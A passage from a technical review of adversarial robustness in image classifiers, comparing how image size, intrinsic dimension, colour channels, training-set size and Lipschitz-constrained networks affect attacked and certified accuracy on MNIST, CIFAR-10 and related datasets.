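A better-controlled test increases the number of values per image without adding information. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish a dataset's ambient dimension, the number of values per image, from its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. They estimated the intrinsic dimension using local principal component analysis (PCA), maximum likelihood, and a method based on each image's two nearest neighbours.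 The last three rows of the table are for photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

| Images | Ambient dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |
| Dogs and churches, 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| Dogs and churches, 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
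| Dogs and churches, 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

Two methods put the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 at about twice that of MNIST, but local PCA puts it at less than a quarter of MNIST's, so it is uncertain which dataset has the higher one. The estimates for images of dogs and churches are more useful because they hardly change when the number of values per image rises 25-fold.

Training images barely vary in most directions of the space of possible images, so ordinary training does little to make a network insensitive to changes in those directions. An attacker can use them. For a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence on clustered data, Haldar and colleagues proved that the L-infinity perturbation needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero as the gap grows between the dimension of the input space and the intrinsic dimension of the data.

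They tested this on MNIST by surrounding each digit with a border of mid-grey pixels. A border three pixels wide gives an image of 34 by 34 pixels, or 1,156 values, and does not change the distance between any two images. Networks trained in the ordinary way became less robust as the border grew. The L2 perturbation needed to fool them shrank and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, and they also became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Padding the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST had the same effect under L-infinity attacks.

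Padding doesn't reduce the achievable robustness, because a classifier could crop the border. But networks don't learn from ordinary training to ignore pixels that never change.

Haldar and colleagues trained networks on the dogs and churches at each of the three resolutions, without adversarial training, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Clean accuracy was about 99% at every resolution, but the networks were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks at higher resolutions. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training would close the dimension gap by filling in the missing directions, though it would need many more examples, but they didn't test this.

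### Photographs at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that image size also affects robustly trained networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, they shrank high-resolution images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators (ResynthDB), where the networks had to identify which generator made each picture.

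The study covered 192 networks, combining four network designs, four types of training or defence, four resolutions and three datasets. For each one, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used PGD to find the mean squared change per value that was enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their results for ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, into a typical change per value, measured in brightness steps out of 255.

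| Dataset and training | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Food-30, adversarial | 4.53 | 3.11 | 2.37 | 1.92 |
| ResynthDB, ordinary | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| ResynthDB, adversarial | 1.83 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Adversarial training made the networks more robust at every resolution, but it didn't remove the effect of size. When image width increases from 64 to 400 pixels, √d increases by a factor of 6.25. Over that range, the change these networks could tolerate fell by a factor of 2.4 on Food-30 and 15 on ResynthDB, so the decline doesn't follow a single square-root law.

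These results seem to contradict those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that sufficiently strong PGD training removed the dependence on size. One difference is that copied pixels add no information, whereas a sharper photograph contains finer detail. A network may rely on that detail, which small perturbations can alter. This would be a particular problem on ResynthDB, where the traces left by an image generator may be very faint.

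Fine detail can also help, however. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes. Vulnerability still depended on size, but PGD training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the original 256-by-256 photographs than on shrunken versions.

The two studies also measured robustness differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared vulnerability at equal clean accuracy, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compared the perturbations needed to fool networks whose clean accuracy tended to be higher at higher resolutions. Under very small perturbations, the high-resolution networks could still classify more images correctly overall.

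Training strength may also explain part of the disagreement. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used a training attack of 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an L2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by 4.6 brightness levels at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. The high-resolution networks may therefore have had much weaker adversarial training relative to image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead kept the limit per value constant.

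Results from one of the four designs suggest that the network's input size isn't the whole explanation. This design used CLIP, a pre-trained image model that resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it. After adversarial training on Food-30, the change needed to fool it still fell from 0.65 brightness steps for 64-pixel images to 0.29 for 400-pixel images. A sharper original gives the attacker finer patterns to choose from, even if the classifier always processes the same number of pixels.

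Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from the images or from the design of the networks. Concentration of measure doesn't answer this question either, because the bound of Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero for these photographs and so guarantees nothing.

Even if the effect on robust networks is real, it is small compared with the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 images have 3.9 times as many values as MNIST images. A fourfold increase on Food-30, from 64 to 128 pixels per side, reduced the change that the adversarially trained ResNet-50 could tolerate by about a third. The full √d effect would roughly halve the tolerable radius, taking MNIST from 0.3 to about 0.15. That is still almost five times the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, where certified accuracy is far lower than on MNIST. ResynthDB showed a larger drop, by a factor of 2.5, but its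 classes depend on unusually subtle cues.

### Certificates on enlarged images

None of the five studies trained networks for certification, but the rescaling argument also applies to certified accuracy. The best MNIST network in CTBENCH had a certified accuracy of 93.95% on the test digits at a radius of 0.3. Adding a first layer that averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels would let it classify the 56-by-56 digits. If no pixel changes by more than 0.3, no average does either, so every certificate would remain valid and certified accuracy would still be 93.95%. A large number of input values therefore does not by itself prevent high certified accuracy.

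Enlarging the images could still make certified training harder. For a single linear unit, the radius of the IBP interval is ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which grows with √d under random initialization. Units in a convolutional layer take input from only a small patch of fixed size, so larger images would widen the intervals mainly in later, fully connected layers.

An averaging layer doesn't widen the intervals, because its weights are positive and add up to 1. Certified training on enlarged digits would need to find weights that work in a similar way. PGD training appears to find such weights, but the five studies don't establish whether IBP-based training would.

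## Separating colour from image content

Most of the extra values in a CIFAR-10 photograph come from colour. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 values, 31% more than an MNIST digit, and the red, green and blue channels triple that to 3,072. Copying pixels doesn't test the effect of colour, because the three channels carry different information. The two datasets also show different things, so comparing them directly can't separate the effect of colour from that of content. Other datasets share some properties with each.

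| Dataset | Channels | Pixels | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 28 × 28 | handwritten digits |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 28 × 28 | clothing, shoes and bags |
| SVHN | 3 | 32 × 32 | digits in photographs of house numbers |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 1 | 32 × 32 | animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 32 × 32 | animals and vehicles |

### Greyscale clothing

Ding and colleagues trained networks on Fashion-MNIST in the same way as on MNIST, which implies a radius of 0.3. They made a second version of Fashion-MNIST with the Canny edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness as lines and so reduces each picture to a black-and-white outline. The table compares their results on both versions with those on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

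| Dataset | Pixel values | Radius | Clean, standard training | Clean, PGD training | Adversarial, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | nearly binary | 0.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | many shades | 0.3 | 92.7 | 81.2 | 65.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | binary | 0.3 | 88.3 | 87.2 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | many shades | 8/255 | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | binary | 8/255 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

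Fashion-MNIST images are greyscale and have no more pixels than MNIST images, yet adversarial accuracy was 30 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. Robustness can therefore be much lower than on MNIST even without colour.

Edge detection removed information, which lowered clean accuracy under standard training by 4.4 points but raised adversarial accuracy by 21 points. Outlines of clothing are harder to tell apart than digits, though an attack adds little to the difficulty. As with other binary images, a classifier could remove the perturbation by rounding its input. With rounding, the network with standard training would have a certified accuracy of 88.3% at a perturbation size of 0.3.

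The saturated photographs still had three colour channels, and the attack reduced accuracy on them by less than one point. In these experiments, the damage from an attack depended on whether the pixels were binary, regardless of colour.

### Certified accuracy on greyscale images

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) reports that L-infinity-distance networks reach certified accuracies of 93.09% on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, 79.23% on Fashion-MNIST at 0.1 and 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

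A certificate also holds at every smaller radius, so the MNIST figure at 0.1 would be at least 93.09%, 14 points above the Fashion-MNIST figure. Mao and colleagues reported even higher MNIST results at 0.1.

By the same reasoning, Fashion-MNIST is at least 44 points above CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This larger drop can't be attributed to colour, because the two datasets also differ in image size and content. Fashion-MNIST shows clothing on an empty background, while CIFAR-10 shows objects in ordinary scenes.

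*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) provides a more recent comparison, using the L2 norm. It covers fully connected ReLU networks trained with a method that limits how fast their outputs can change. Two of its datasets come from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. The table gives accuracies in percent, assuming the network's arithmetic is exact.

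| Dataset | Classes | L2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 |
| EMNIST, balanced | 47 | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 |
| EMNIST, by class | 62 | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 |

The network for the 62-class version of EMNIST had the same design as the one for CIFAR-10, but it certified more than twice as many images at more than twice the radius, despite having six times as many classes. Handwriting thus remains fairly easy to certify even when the classification task is much harder.

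The CIFAR-10 certificates were also more sensitive to rounding errors. Allowing for these errors in 32-bit arithmetic lowered certified accuracy to 27.52% at best on CIFAR-10, but only to 75.01% on the 62-class EMNIST.

However, much of the CIFAR-10 shortfall in this comparison comes from the type of network. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which used the same MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, cites a certified accuracy of 78.1% for more advanced CIFAR-10 networks at 0.141. It suggests that fully connected ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10. This limitation would lower certified accuracy even if the photographs had no colour.

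### Digits in colour photographs

Like MNIST, SVHN is a digit-recognition task, but its images are colour photographs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used IBP to train the same three network designs on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, then applied a complete verifier with a time limit of ten minutes per image. The next table gives the certified accuracies calculated from the paper's error rates.

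| Dataset | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.77 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.95 |
| SVHN | 0.01 (2.55/255) | 62.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.04 |

At a radius of 0.01, certified accuracy was at least 35 points lower on SVHN than on MNIST, although both contain the ten digits. Accuracy on SVHN was 12 points higher than on CIFAR-10, at a slightly larger radius. Limiting the classes to digits therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't raise certified accuracy to the level seen on MNIST.

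These results are from 2018. Newer methods have raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to more than 64%, so they could probably exceed the SVHN figure too.

The drop from MNIST to SVHN could also have causes other than colour. House numbers vary in typeface, lighting and background, and a digit may contrast weakly with the wall behind it. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), some SVHN images are close to greyscale. An attacker can still change all three channels of such an image separately, but its colours are of little use to the classifier.

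### MNIST and CIFAR-10 in identical networks

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, converted MNIST images to the CIFAR-10 format. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copied the grey values into three channels, so both datasets had 3,072 values per image. They then trained LeNet, ResNet-50 and a network with one fully connected hidden layer of 7,500 units on each dataset. They trained each design 20 times per dataset, using the same 20 sets of random initial weights for both datasets.

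All the networks had ordinary training. For the attack, Kunhardt and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step and raises or lowers each value by ε, whichever increases the loss. They measured accuracy f(ε) at nine radii from 0 to 0.3 and summarised the results as

R = (area under f from 0 to 0.3) / (0.3 × f(0))

R is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy. Dividing by the clean accuracy f(0) prevents a network from scoring higher merely because it classifies more unaltered images correctly.

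To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, Kunhardt and colleagues also averaged each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, pixel by pixel. They trained some networks to classify the digit in these blended images and others to classify the object. The table gives the average R at the end of training.

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.572 | 0.313 |
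| Blended, name the digit | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.084 | 0.023 |

MNIST kept a large advantage over CIFAR-10 when the number of pixels, the number of channels and the initial weights were the same. LeNet gave a similar result, with 0.521 on MNIST and 0.097 on CIFAR-10. Having three channels therefore doesn't by itself make a dataset as vulnerable as CIFAR-10. In preliminary tests, the enlarged digits were slightly less robust than the originals, but those tests used different network designs, so the cause is unclear.

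Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that both the task and the images affect robustness. On images that blended a digit with an object, networks that named the digit were more robust than networks that named the object. Networks trained on blended images were less robust than those trained on the original images.

Lower contrast may explain most of the second effect. Averaging a digit with a photograph reduces the difference between the digit's strokes and its background from 1 to 0.5. If nothing else changed, a perturbation of 0.15 would do as much damage to a blended digit as one of 0.3 does to an ordinary digit. R would then fall to about half its MNIST value, or slightly above half if some accuracy remained at radii above 0.3. The measured values were 52% of the MNIST value for ResNet-50 and 48% for the fully connected network.

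Contrast also complicates the comparison between tasks. In a blended image, the digit consists of nearly uniform strokes, while recognising the object depends on finer and often fainter differences. A network that classifies the digit may be more robust because an attacker has to make larger changes to hide the digit. This would also explain why SVHN, where the digits have no guaranteed contrast, is much harder to certify than MNIST.

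The experiment can't show how much robustness each dataset allows, because FGSM is a weak attack and Kunhardt and colleagues used no robust training. Their ResNet-50 networks classified about 80% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. If that accuracy fell to chance (10%) at every radius above zero, R would still be about 0.125, close to the 0.139 they measured. The CIFAR-10 networks therefore had almost no robustness to compare over most of the range of radii.

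Kunhardt and colleagues also trained networks on one dataset and then on the other. A network's robustness depended almost entirely on the dataset it trained on last. Starting with CIFAR-10 hardly changed the final R on MNIST, which was 0.569 instead of 0.572 for ResNet-50. Starting with MNIST raised LeNet's R on CIFAR-10 from 0.097 to 0.109 but made the other two designs slightly less robust.

### Three channels and interval bounds

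In certified training, colour could cause harm by widening the intervals that IBP calculates. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels adds up 9 inputs for a greyscale image and 27 for a colour image, so the radius r of its interval is:

greyscale: r = ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₉|)

colour: r = ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₂₇|)

If all the weights have the same size, the colour interval is three times as wide as the greyscale one at the same perturbation radius. But researchers use much smaller radii on CIFAR-10. With weights of size 0.1, the interval's half-width r is 9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.27 for MNIST at 0.3 and 27 × 0.1 × 8/255 = 0.085 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 interval is less than a third as wide, despite the extra channels.

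Assuming equal weights can also overstate how much colour widens the interval. Under standard random initialization, tripling the inputs widens it by a factor of only √3. A network could also divide each greyscale weight equally among the three channels, which would not widen the interval at all.

| Size of the colour weights | Colour interval relative to greyscale, same radius | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 relative to MNIST at 0.3 |
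|---|---|---|
| Same as greyscale | 3.00 | 0.31 |
| Standard random initialization | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| Each greyscale weight divided by three | 1.00 | 0.10 |

An interval's width matters only relative to the differences the network has to detect. If the three channels of a pixel have equal values, tripling the total weight triples both the filter's output and the width of its interval, so the relative uncertainty stays the same. The relative uncertainty is higher for a filter that responds to colour by subtracting one channel from another. For example, if a pixel has a red value of 0.6 and a green value of 0.5, subtracting green from red gives 0.1, but a perturbation of up to 8/255 per channel gives an interval from 0.037 to 0.163. The channels of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so the differences between them are often small and easy to disturb.

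The number of colour channels directly affects only the first layer. In the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained, the first layer has 64 filters, so each unit in the next 3-by-3 layer sums 9 × 64 = 576 inputs, whether or not the image had colour. Any extra width in the first layer's bounds carries through to the scores, but colour does not add another factor at each later layer.

### Averaging the channels

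The best possible certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at least as high in colour as in greyscale. This follows from the definitions rather than from experiments.

Suppose each greyscale pixel is the average of its red, green and blue values, and a classifier has a certificate for the greyscale image. A colour classifier can average the three channels and then apply the greyscale classifier. As with the enlarged digits, averaging can't increase the L-infinity size of a perturbation or widen IBP's intervals, so the greyscale certificate at ε also holds for the colour image at ε.

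Under the L2 norm, averaging makes the certificate stronger. If an attacker changes the three values of a pixel by a, b and c, the change in their average satisfies

((a + b + c) / 3)² ≤ (a² + b² + c²) / 3

Summing over all the pixels shows that averaging the colour channels divides the L2 size of a perturbation by at least √3. A certificate for an L2 radius of 0.1 on the greyscale image therefore covers a radius of 0.173 on the colour image. Common greyscale conversions weight red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114 to match human vision. These weights also add to 1, so the L-infinity radius carries over unchanged, while the L2 radius grows by a factor of about 1.5.

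Colour can therefore do harm only if training fails to find a colour classifier at least as robust as the best greyscale one. Greyscale CIFAR-10 could still be hard to certify, because it would have many shades of grey, varied scenes and animals that look alike.

### How robust networks use colour

Colour can also help a robust network. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) describes a test in which every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image is replaced with the image's average colour, which removes all shapes. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 8% of these uniform images correctly, no better than guessing, while networks adversarially trained under the L2 norm reached 16 to 18%.

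Average colour is a weak clue to the class, but it is hard for an L2 attacker to change. Each colour channel has 1,024 values, so a perturbation of L2 size ε can shift the channel's average by at most ε/32, or about 0.016 at ε = 0.5. An L-infinity attacker can shift the average by the full radius, so this protection applies mainly to the L2 norm.

Adversarial training may also lead a network to treat the channels unequally. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the loss of an adversarially trained image network had more near-zero gradients in the green channel than in the red or blue. Another robust training method produced much less imbalance. Neither result shows whether having three channels makes a network more or less robust.

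### Colour and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, come closest to a direct test. They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a first step that converts each photograph to greyscale. Some of the training used their recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, which applies one function to every pixel's colour, so pixels with the same colour change in the same way. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered images, under the recolouring attack, and under an L-infinity attack at 8/255.

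| Input and training | No attack | Recolouring attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, ordinary training | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Greyscale, ordinary training | 88.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour, trained against recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 |
| Greyscale, trained against recolouring | 85.8 | 38.9 | 4.2 |

Greyscale conversion makes a network immune to changes of hue that leave brightness the same. After adversarial training, however, the greyscale network was seven points less accurate than the colour network under the recolouring attack, partly because it recognised fewer photographs to begin with. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) also found that greyscale conversion lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 93.7% to 86.3%.

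For an L-infinity attack, converting images to greyscale inside the network is nearly the same as using a greyscale dataset, because an attacker can produce any greyscale change of up to ε by changing all three channels equally, unless one of them is already close to 0 or 1. But Laidlaw and Feizi did not train either network in the last two rows against L-infinity perturbations, and accuracies of 5.7% and 4.2% are too low to show what such training would achieve.

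None of these studies trained matching networks on colour and greyscale CIFAR-10 with PGD or a certified method at the same L-infinity radius, so they did not measure the effect of colour on certified accuracy. If greyscale networks proved more robust, adding a fixed averaging layer would give colour networks the same certified accuracy without changing the photographs or the verifier.

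## Lipschitz networks and the amount of training data

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness takes more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, but their experiments measured robustness by attacking the networks. With Lipschitz networks, the same claim can be tested using certified robustness. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance.

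### A certificate from the score margin

A network is 1-Lipschitz if moving its input by some L2 distance never moves its list of class scores by more than that distance. An attacker with an L2 radius of ε can therefore move the scores by at most ε. The most harmful move lowers the winning score by ε/√2 and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which reduces the margin between them by √2 × ε. The prediction can't change as long as some margin is left, so:

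certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / √2

If a photograph scores 0.70 for cat, 0.40 for dog and less for every other class, the margin is 0.30 and the certified radius is 0.21. This covers 36/255 (0.141), the smallest of the usual L2 radii for CIFAR-10, but not the next one, 72/255. These two radii require margins of 0.20 and 0.40.

An L2 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, allows each value to change by only about 0.65 brightness steps. That is less than a third of the change an L-infinity radius of 2/255 allows, so certified accuracies for the two norms are not comparable.

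A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network limits how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but that the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same photograph to a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

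### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most it can multiply the distance between two inputs. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the most that W can stretch any input. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double a distance could together multiply it by 1,024. Any number of 1-Lipschitz layers form a 1-Lipschitz network.

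Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that such a matrix preserves every distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A rotation in two dimensions is an example. Training can set the angle to any value, and the layer still won't stretch its input.

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the limit:

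- A penalty in the loss pulls the weights towards orthogonality, although they may not reach it exactly.
- A formula converts unrestricted parameters into weights that always obey the limit. Prach and Lampert used two layers of this type, AOL and CPL. AOL, for example, shrinks each column of the weight matrix according to how much it overlaps with the others.
- The training algorithm starts with orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal.

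The layers between the matrices must also stay within the limit. ReLU does, but it discards negative values, which shrinks distances more than necessary. Lipschitz networks usually replace it with MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all. They generally leave out batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, and attention, the central operation of transformers, because neither is compatible with a tight limit.

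Training also has to produce wide margins. Prach and Lampert subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score before calculating the loss, so the loss is low only when the network scores the correct class higher than every other class by more than the offset.

### Certified accuracy and the size of the training set

Prach and Lampert use a default radius of 36/255 for all three datasets, so their results compare MNIST and CIFAR-10 at the same radius. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on random subsets of each training set. They made proportionally more passes through smaller subsets, so training on fewer images took just as much computation.

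On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, which reached 62% on the full set. The MNIST curve flattened as accuracy neared 100%. The CIFAR-100 curve was almost flat at the smallest sizes, where the networks did little better than guessing, and then rose. Prach and Lampert interpret the three curves as parts of a single S-shaped curve, with MNIST near the top and CIFAR-10 on the steep middle part.

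The networks that reached that position on MNIST were smaller. The convolutional network had 16 base channels instead of 64, and the fully connected network was a third as wide.

Training longer on a fixed set of images raised certified accuracy less than adding data did, and the gains shrank as training continued. Building knowledge of images into the network through convolutional layers also helped little, although Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that it might reduce the need for data. After long training, convolutional and fully connected networks had very similar certified accuracies, whereas convolution makes a large difference to ordinary accuracy.

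Prach and Lampert offer a possible reason for the steady gain per doubling. If a classifier does better when a test image has a close neighbour in the training set, its accuracy should depend on the distance to the nearest neighbour. With n images that vary in d* independent ways, this distance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d*). They estimated d* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, close to two of the three estimates by Haldar and colleagues. At that value, doubling the data brings the nearest neighbour only 2.4% closer, and getting a neighbour at an L2 distance of about 1 would require at least 10³¹ images.

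The same two methods put MNIST's intrinsic dimension at about 14. At that dimension, doubling the training set would bring the nearest neighbour 4.8% closer. This could help explain why networks trained on a similar number of images do much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. But Haldar and colleagues' third method gave MNIST the higher dimension, and a neural network need not behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

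### Strong and faint directions in the photographs

Prach and Lampert next looked for features that an ordinary network can use but a robust one can't. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a dataset's images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 such components. They removed some of these from every image and trained new networks on what was left. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

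| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test | Certified, training | Certified, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |
| 1 to 512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 1 to 16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network classified 85% of test images correctly from them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network did no better than guessing from these components, even on its training images. The 16 strongest components contain 72% of the variance. A standard network could fit at least 99% of the training images with them, but it classified only 43% of the test images correctly.

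When Prach and Lampert combined the 16 strongest components with the faint ones, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%. The strong features in this dataset are robust but generalize poorly, while the faint ones generalize well but aren't robust.

A robust classifier may be able to use a set of directions even if images vary only slightly along each one. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives the images a total variance of about 192. Two per cent of that, spread over 2,560 directions, leaves a typical variation of 0.04 in each. An attacker with a radius of 0.141 can easily erase the variation along any one direction. But across all 2,560 directions together, two photographs typically differ by about 2.8, or 20 times the radius. A robust classifier for these images might therefore exist, although training this network didn't produce one.

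The limit is much firmer for the faintest 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance. Two images of different classes can't both be robust unless the distance between them is more than twice the radius, or 0.28, and in these components two images differ by only about that much. A standard network still classified 39% of test images correctly from these components.

The faint directions also explain less of the shortfall than one might infer from the 85% figure. Removing them lowered the standard network's accuracy by only three points and the robust network's by one. With the 512 strongest components, standard accuracy was still 30 points higher than certified accuracy, compared with 32 points on the full images. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from the directions that hold 98% of the variance.

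### Fitting the training images robustly

Low certified accuracy could mean that 1-Lipschitz networks are too restricted to separate the classes. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) took this view in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, writing that the best Lipschitz networks tended to underfit and that an earlier design couldn't overfit the CIFAR-10 training set even when enlarged.

Prach and Lampert found that 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the training data. They trained for 3,000 passes over the data without random cropping or other augmentation, and set the offset to √2, the margin needed for a radius of 1. Their fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, which is about seven times the usual 36/255. Certified accuracy on the test images was much lower at every radius.

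The differences in training may explain the disagreement. With augmentation, the network sees a new version of each image on every pass, so there is more to fit, and Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting took many passes. Their result shows that capacity isn't the limit for 50,000 fixed images. They don't claim that the same networks could fit every possible photograph of these classes, and they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

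They also checked whether the design prevents generalization by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and zero certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. The architecture could therefore generalize well, but no setting they tried made it both generalize well and be robust.

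### A problem where robustness needs exponentially more data

Prach and Lampert proved that this combination can occur even when a perfect robust classifier exists. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems with dimension

d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, log₂ n is 15.6, so d is 16 + 7 = 23.

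Each example then has 22 strong entries, each randomly +1 or −1, which allows 2²² = 4,194,304 combinations. A hidden rule φ assigns each combination a label of +1 or −1, with no pattern relating labels to combinations. The 23rd entry is faint and equals δ times the label, where δ is very small.

Ordinary learning is trivial, because the sign of the faint entry always gives the correct label. There is also a classifier that is perfectly accurate under any perturbation smaller than 1. It ignores the faint entry, rounds the strong entries to +1 or −1 and looks up the label in φ.

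A learner doesn't know φ, however, and an attacker can set the faint entry to zero with a perturbation of size δ. The learner then has to rely on the combinations in its training set. These are at most 50,000 of the 4,194,304, or 1.2%. On the other 98.8% it can only guess, so its average robust accuracy is at most

1.2% + 98.8% / 2 = 50.6%

Every added dimension doubles the number of combinations, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, the amount grows only roughly in proportion to √d.

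The theorem averages over every possible rule φ, and nearly all of these rules are random. Photographs have regularities that a learner can use, such as that a slightly different picture of a cat is usually still a cat. Results on real images also show that the theorem doesn't apply to them literally. With 3,072 values per image, random labels would leave robust accuracy at chance level, yet Prach and Lampert certified 62% of the CIFAR-10 test images. MNIST images have 784 values, far more than 23, and networks learn to classify them robustly from 60,000 examples.

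A second theorem gives an amount of data that is always enough if a robust classifier exists at an L-infinity radius of δ. With 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, a nearest-neighbour classifier then reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at half that radius. For robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, δ is 16/255 and the number of examples has about 3,700 digits. Neither theorem therefore gives a practical estimate of how many photographs would be enough. The component experiments are better evidence that CIFAR-10 shares some of the construction's features, though in a much milder form.

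### Generated training images

It is hard to collect millions more photographs like those in CIFAR-10, so researchers generate images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, used images from a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. In every pass, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real.

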